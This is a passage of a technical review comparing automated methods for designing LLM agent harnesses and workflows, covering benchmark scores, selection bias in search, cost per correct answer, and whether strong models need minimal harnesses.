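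In TextCraft, for example, the game rejects the command "get quartz" and requires "get 1 quartz". ADIAS identified this recurring failure and added code to correct the format. A version with only a raw archive kept returning to two earlier high-scoring programs and tried new prompts and command rules, but never discovered that the command needed a number.

Jiang and colleagues argue that ADIAS combines the expressiveness of open code with a search that is easier to guide. This describes the design reasonably well, but they never varied the limit of three components, so the results don't show whether a limit of one or ten, or no limit, would have done as well.

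### What else differs in the ADIAS comparison

Scores don't rise steadily with how much of the program a method can edit. Named components beat Meta-Harness on all five benchmarks, although Meta-Harness could change more. DGM-Hyperagents scores 22.6 points higher on average than Meta-Harness, though both can edit the whole program. DGM-Hyperagents also leads the named components by an average of 8.7 points, but almost all of that lead comes from TextCraft. On the other four benchmarks, DGM-Hyperagents averages 59.3 and the named components average 58.6.

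Before its first round, ADIAS also searches for public information about the task, such as rules, common mistakes and useful techniques. The search excludes test answers and solutions to particular tasks, but the other methods don't get this help. Jiang and colleagues removed it in an ablation on three benchmarks:

| Version | τ-Bench returns | ALFWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
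| Full ADIAS | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 88.8 |
| No public information | 75.0 | 82.8 | 61.0 | 72.9 |
| Raw archive instead of problem record | 65.6 | 60.4 | 32.0 | 52.7 |
| Always revise the best program | 71.9 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| Always revise the latest program | 62.5 | 41.0 | 60.0 | 54.5 |

DGM-Hyperagents averages 68.3 on these three benchmarks. Without the public information, ADIAS leads it by only 4.7 points instead of 20.5, does worse on TextCraft, and only ties with the handcrafted agent on τ-Bench.

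Every version in this table can edit the whole program, yet their averages range from 52.7 to 88.8. How a search records failures and chooses its starting point can evidently matter more than the difference in scope between named components and open code. Most of these results come from a single search, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a spread of 36 points is hard to attribute to luck alone.

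SkillOpt scored low partly because it could not change the agent's structure. Jiang and colleagues attribute its score of zero on ALFWorld to the lack of a memory mechanism, which it could not add. The handcrafted agent has such a mechanism and scored 70.9. A fairer test of prompt editing would start from that agent. The result shows that prompt editing can't make up for an inadequate harness, but it is little evidence of how much prompt editing could improve a good one.

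The methods ran for the same number of rounds but used different amounts of computation. On τ-Bench, ADIAS used 8.1 million tokens for design work, while the other automated methods used between 1.0 and 4.7 million. Extra tokens don't explain the whole lead, since the raw-archive version used 7.7 million and scored 65.6. ADIAS also revised parts of its own optimisation code in some runs, so it could edit more than the agent program.

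Using the same model as designer and executor removes one difference between methods, but it may favour those that need less skill from the designer. Lee and colleagues had run Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding agent. With one model in both roles, it scored 43.8 on τ-Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.1 with GLM-5.2, where it beat DGM-Hyperagents (65.6) and named components (62.5). The order reversed with GPT-5.4, with named components scoring 75.0, DGM-Hyperagents 71.9 and Meta-Harness 65.6. ADIAS led with all four models tested.

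These rankings are based on 32 test tasks, so one task is worth 3.1 points. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same finished agents a second time, the score for named components fell from 56.2 to 37.5, and the score for DGM-Hyperagents fell from 59.4 to 43.8. ADIAS scored 81.3 both times.

Two larger tests give steadier results. The first used all kinds of retail requests in τ-Bench, with 115 test tasks and a bigger search budget. The second repeated the complete search three times on ALFWorld. In the table, the retail scores are averages over two runs of each finished agent, and the ALFWorld scores are averages over the three searches.

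| Method | τ-Bench, all retail tasks | ALFWorld, three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 58.1 | 54.7 ± 19.2 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 61.3 | 71.6 ± 3.3 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 66.1 | 81.1 ± 2.4 |
| ADIAS | 80.4 | 93.3 ± 1.3 |

In both tests, named components beat the two open-code baselines, whereas the five-benchmark averages suggest the opposite for DGM-Hyperagents. On ALFWorld, the lead over DGM-Hyperagents is 9.5 points, or about four standard errors, though three searches give only a rough estimate of the spread. On the retail tasks, the handcrafted agent averaged 67.8 and beat every automated method except ADIAS.

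### Where the results agree and conflict

FLOWRIGHT and ADIAS both include cases where a more restricted space did better. In FLOWRIGHT, capsules beat separate parts, and in ADIAS, named components beat two open-code methods in the larger tests. Both also show the harm of leaving out something the task needs. A fixed pool scored 4.83 points lower than one that could grow, and SkillOpt could not add a memory. Both findings fit the earlier argument about p.

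The experiments rank code differently, but they test different kinds of code and measure different outcomes. Code came first in FLOWRIGHT, Python came fourth for executable output in SEW, and open code produced both the best score and one of the worst in the ADIAS comparison. FLOWRIGHT's "code" is a list of typed blocks, SEW's is a Python description of a workflow, and the programs in the ADIAS comparison contain the whole harness. FLOWRIGHT never executed any Python, so its result is not evidence for choosing Python. FLOWRIGHT and ADIAS measure success on tasks, while SEW measures whether the output runs.

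*Polymath* (2025) reports another result that seems to count against code. Its code workflows performed poorly without optimisation because they could not correct errors partway through. Adding a graph of subtasks above the code, with rules for rerunning steps or jumping to others, improved results by an average of 30.7%. That combination beat a text-directed agent by only 1.4%. Ordinary code can also contain retries and jumps, so the large gain may come from error recovery rather than from the graph.

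FLOWRIGHT's ranking may not hold for larger models. A stronger generator would make fewer mistakes in any notation, which could shrink the differences, although the capsule result suggests that a modest increase in size may not be enough. Accuracy also depends on the executor. When Qwen3.5-9B designed workflows and created new skills for a 4-billion-parameter executor, accuracy was 29.57%, compared with 32.09% when the smaller model filled every role. Guo and colleagues suggest that the larger model wrote workflows suited to an executor of its own ability. A notation that encourages more elaborate workflows could therefore help one executor and hurt another.

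Small differences between representations are also expensive to measure. Suppose that repeated searches vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, about what DGM-Hyperagents showed on ALFWorld. With k searches for each representation, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 3^2}{k}}$$

For a difference of 1 point to equal two standard errors, k has to be 72. By the same formula, a difference of 10 points needs only one search of each kind, though the experiment then couldn't estimate the standard deviation. FLOWRIGHT's training runs may have a much smaller standard deviation, but its gap between code and schema after training is only 0.94 points, so it matters how much the runs vary.

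## Whether the search repays its cost

A search can find a better workflow and still be a poor use of money, because the same budget might achieve more if spent on several attempts at each task or on a stronger model. A good hand-designed workflow also avoids the cost of a search.

### The cost of each correct answer

El and colleagues repeated the ADAS search with its original models and varied which earlier designs the meta-agent received. In the first version it received every earlier design, as in ADAS. In the second it received only the seven hand-designed agents that start the archive, so it could not learn from its own attempts. In the third, the evolutionary version, it received the seven best designs so far. The table gives test scores averaged over three searches of 30 iterations.

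| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | All earlier designs | Starting agents only | Seven best designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse when shown all of its earlier designs than when shown none, mostly because of MGSM. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version improves on both alternatives. That holds for the validation scores, where its best agents averaged 60.3, against 60.0 for the version shown no earlier designs, but the latter scored higher on the test sets. With three searches for each version, these differences are too small to show which of the two is better.

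To find out when a search pays for itself, El and colleagues compare the cost per correct answer. Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c_d and c_h the running costs per question of the designed and hand-designed agents, and a_d and a_h their accuracies. After n questions the two agents cost the same per correct answer if

$$\frac{C_0 + n\,c_d}{n\,a_d} = \frac{c_h}{a_h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{C_0}{\frac{a_d}{a_h}\,c_h - c_d}$$

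The search can pay off only if the denominator is positive. On DROP, the agent from the version without feedback scored 72.6 and the hand-designed agent scored 64.8, a ratio of 1.12, so the first could cost at most 12% more per question than the second. On MMLU the limit was 8%. Both agents stayed under their limits and broke even after about 15,000 questions. One of the original ADAS searches cost 300 dollars, so an agent would have to save 2 cents per question to recover that over 15,000 questions.

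No other combination of benchmark and version ever broke even. The MGSM agent from the version without feedback could have cost up to 35% more per question and still broken even, so it must have cost more than that. Cutting all model prices by the same factor wouldn't change these results, because C₀, c_d and c_h would all shrink by that factor.

However, this calculation counts only the tokens spent on a wrong answer as its cost. El and colleagues say it suits domains with strong verifiers, where a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again. Elsewhere, accuracy may be worth far more than tokens. Suppose each correct answer is worth a dollar, the search costs 300 dollars and the designed agent costs half a cent more per question. The 13.4-point gain on MGSM then repays the search after about 2,300 questions, while the 1.3-point gain on GPQA takes 37,500. A cheaper search would repay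 its cost sooner. Training MaAS for MATH cost only 3.38 dollars, whereas El and colleagues studied only searches that repeatedly write, test and revise whole agents.

A search might also recover more of its cost if the user kept several of its designs and chose the best one for each question. El and colleagues found little to gain from this, because the designs tended to succeed on the same questions. Yet 95.3% of the MGSM validation questions were solved by at least one of the 90 designs from the version without feedback, while the best single design averaged 56.2%. Some of that difference comes from having 90 attempts. Running one agent 90 times would show how much, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

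### Why the winning score is too high

A search returns the candidate with the highest validation score, which is partly the luckiest candidate. Suppose 30 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the search scores each on 160 validation tasks. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{160}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.04 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will appear to score about 86.5%, although it is no better than the rest. This selection error is smaller when all candidates answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers every score together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected advantage falls from 6.5 points to 4.6.

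In El and colleagues' study, the best MMLU agent from the evolutionary search fell from 76.6% on the validation questions to 65.8% on the test questions. On GPQA, the best agent fell from 33.8% to 28.5%, below the hand-designed agent. Differences in difficulty between the two sets may explain part of these drops. Each GPQA score came from 160 evaluations, five runs on each of only 32 questions. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the executor, but not the chance effect of which questions the researchers drew.

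A larger design space can make selection error worse by lowering the share of good candidates. Suppose three of the 30 candidates have a true accuracy of 85% and the other 27 have 80%. With independent errors, the search returns one of the good ones about 66% of the time. If a larger space leaves only one good candidate among the 30, the search returns it about 33% of the time, even though it has generated and tested that candidate. The winning score would be about 88% in the first case and 87% in the second, so a researcher could hardly tell the two cases apart by that score. A larger space may also produce less similar programs, whose errors are less correlated, which increases the amount by which the winner's score overstates its accuracy. But if the larger space contains a workflow that scores 95%, an error of 3 points is unlikely to keep the search from selecting it.

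Noise of this size is common in agent experiments. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) reports more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks, in which about 54% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration rather than from changes in configuration. A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the winner but doesn't improve the choice of winner. Improving the choice requires more evaluation during the search, for example by rerunning the five best candidates on new tasks. Halving the standard error takes four times as many evaluations.

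### Harness search against repeated attempts

A harness search runs the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts can raise scores without any change to the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tried to separate the two effects on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks. They gave each method five attempts per task and started from the same harness, which had a single command-line tool:

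- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement revises the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution uses Agentic Harness Engineering to revise one harness for all the tasks.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other two, it could use the tasks' tests for feedback and to pick a successful attempt. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

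| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the starting harness. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, apparently because the changes to the harness were based on wrong conclusions about the model's own ungraded work. With tests, harness evolution gained about 2 points, while parallel sampling gained more than 14.

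The 12.3-point gap between parallel sampling and harness evolution exaggerates the advantage of parallel sampling. The 82.0% for parallel sampling counts any success among five attempts, while the 69.7% for harness evolution is a single-attempt success rate. When any success counts for both methods, parallel sampling leads by 3 points, mostly because of results with GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution led 89.3% to 87.1%.

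Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task, whereas a finished harness needs one. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. If those 55 tasks take five attempts each, the search uses 275 runs, and a harness that matched parallel sampling would need fewer runs in total after 69 new tasks. But the evolved harness averaged 63.2% on the held-out tasks, the same as the starting one. Its score rose 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, didn't change with GPT-5.4 and fell 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help.

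Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to edits that record specific fixes instead of general strategies. For example, after a compiler build failed, harness scaling recorded which version of a program to install. A competent agent can often discover this during a single attempt, so storing it saves time but seldom helps the agent complete a task it would otherwise fail.

The Terminal-Bench experiment was a hard test for harness evolution. Ten tasks are too few to choose reliably between versions, since one run on them has a standard error of about 15 points. Each model's held-out score also has a standard error of up to 6 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. HarnessFlow, which had a larger validation set, kept most of its gains on new tasks. The Terminal-Bench result shows that a higher score on the tasks used for the search is poor evidence that an evolved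 harness will transfer to new ones, but it doesn't show that evolved harnesses never transfer.

### Games where changing the harness helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench left little for a harness to improve, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve. They therefore compared harness scaling with sequential refinement on long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. For this comparison, the agent revised its harness separately for each game.

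ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual puzzles in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. Agents are scored on how many actions they take compared with how many a human needs. With Claude Opus 4.8, sequential refinement averaged 43.3 over 25 games and harness scaling averaged 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 21.1 and 38.2, so harness scaling scored about 80% higher with both models. With Opus, it did better on 19 games and worse on four. On the game simulators in EdgeBench, the gain averaged 11% across the two models.

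Much of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from tools that the agents wrote for themselves. When Claude Opus 4.8 could edit only its memory, it averaged 59.3. When it could edit everything, it wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols it had to compare. When it could edit only its memory, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to match the symbols pixel by pixel, and it won the game in 256 actions.

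The ARC-AGI-3 comparison limited each method to 2,000 game actions, but analysing the screen with a tool doesn't count as an action, so harness scaling may have used much more computation. The EdgeBench comparison gave both methods 12 hours, so its smaller gain is a fairer estimate of what harness scaling can achieve with the same resources. Neither experiment tested whether a harness that worked on one game would help with another, so they are evidence for letting an agent build tools while it works, rather than for searching for one reusable design. It is also uncertain how long the advantage on the ARC-AGI-3 games will last, because the hand-designed harness that Wang and colleagues started from reportedly achieves perfect scores on all 25 with Claude Opus 5.0 when its memory is switched on.

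### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher success rate can mean that an agent solves new tasks or that it fails less often on tasks it could already solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first expansion and the second elicitation, and distinguish them by running each agent up to 128 times per task. An agent that solves a task on only 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. Raising its success rate to 90% therefore adds 85 percentage points for a single attempt but only 4 for 64 attempts. If a harness helps only on such tasks, its gain will be large for single attempts but will mostly disappear as the number of attempts grows.

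Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent, to improve harnesses for smaller models. The clearest example was LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges in a legal case. The table shows the percentage of 100 test cases solved.

| Model and harness | One attempt | Any of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | 18.9 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised harness | 44.0 | 56 |
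| GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness | 28.0 | 60 |

On a single attempt, the small model with the optimised harness scored 16 points higher than a model six times its size, but the larger model was ahead from the eleventh attempt on. With the optimised harness, the small model solved seven cases it had never solved before and no longer solved four that it previously had. Cases the model already solved occasionally accounted for 21 points of the 25-point gain on single attempts.

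Qwen3-8B solved 71% to 73% of the hard HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts using optimised harnesses, and 71% using the starting harness. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78%. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions, the smaller model's success rate on single attempts rose to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's, but it still solved only 73% within 128 attempts. The rates within 128 attempts are multiples of 1/41, so the remaining gap of 5 points is only two questions.

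Some harnesses did enable agents to solve new tasks. To find the producer of the film *Blow Out*, an agent first has to look up the film and then the producer. The starting harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the page about the producer in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%. With an optimised harness, GPT-OSS-20B solved 89% of all the HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the starting harness. In all these tasks an agent can gather information, whereas in the classification tasks the harness can only rearrange what the model already has.

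Coverage over 64 attempts is also a doubtful measure for tasks with a short list of possible answers. Symptom2Disease has 22 possible diagnoses, so random guessing would find the right one within 64 attempts 95% of the time. The starting harness reached 96% and the optimised one 95%, so these scores provide almost no evidence of medical skill. LawBench answers are harder to guess because a case can involve several charges.

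Most users get one answer and have no reliable way to pick the best of 64, so elicitation alone may justify the cost of the search for them. Coverage matters more when a program can check the answers, or when a system learns from its own successes and needs examples of tasks it couldn't solve before. But the benefit of elicitation may be limited to one kind of task. When Kim and colleagues moved the classification harness to three new datasets, the share of tasks it solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the starting harness's. One of its rules chose a prompt that allows several labels, which suited criminal charges but gave wrong answers on a banking dataset where each query has exactly one label.

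### Stronger models may need less structure

If strong models work best with almost no harness, searching over complex harnesses will help them little. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that preset structure helps weaker models but holds back stronger ones, because people choose it before the model receives the task. Their harness is a 200-word prompt and a command line. The model sets its own time limits, edits its own conversation history and receives a running count of tokens, cost and time.

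Zeng and colleagues compared this harness with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the developers' own harnesses for three frontier model families. According to *Freehand*, it scored higher in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. The widest margin was on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.1. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% with Freehand at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% with Codex at $14.94. With lower-tier models, the developers' harnesses scored higher, by 5 to 7 points according to alokrm (2026) in *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained*, a partly AI-written summary.

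A small test by Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, illustrates how a preset can cause failures. They gave two models a build that takes 35 seconds. Only one of four runs passed under a harness with a fixed 20-second limit on commands, while all four passed under a harness that let the model choose the limit. The smaller model also did better with less structure, so they didn't reproduce the reversal, but their tasks were few and easy.

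Other evidence for minimal harnesses is mixed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three fuller harnesses with a minimal one, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. In the 12 comparisons, the fuller harness was never clearly better and was clearly worse in five. In *RIFT* (2026), which tests whether agents can reconstruct simulated worlds, three models worked reasonably well with only a command line, though the two weaker ones did worse on one simulator. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), however, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with a minimal harness on 11 of 16 engineering tasks and better on four, while Sonnet 5.5 did better on eight and worse on five. Each result came from one run, and a split as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

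Freehand also beat a harness that offers only a command line but fixes the workflow and time limits, so its advantage depends on which choices it leaves to the model, not only on having few tools. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a reason to keep some structure. Detailed instructions and other parts that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but the value of separating roles or limiting how much each agent has to read doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength. A stronger model may also make more ambitious harnesses possible.

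A strong model can also create structure as it works. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) reports that at most one of six multi-agent workflows beat a single agent when all used GPT-4.1 with the same tools and scoring. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and were less economical. In a separate test on GAIA, a workflow generated during the task scored 66.7%, more than 20 points above the best fixed multi-agent system outside the Claude family. This test was not a controlled comparison, so differences between the models may explain much of that lead.

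Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with general-purpose harnesses designed by people, not with harnesses that a search had adapted to each benchmark, so their results don't show whether a search could improve on Freehand. If they are right about weaker models, a search is most likely to repay its cost when it lets a cheap model replace an expensive one. For example, the adapted harness for budget requests let Gemma 4 match Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that processes thousands of such requests could recover the cost of a search even if the harness never worked for anything else.
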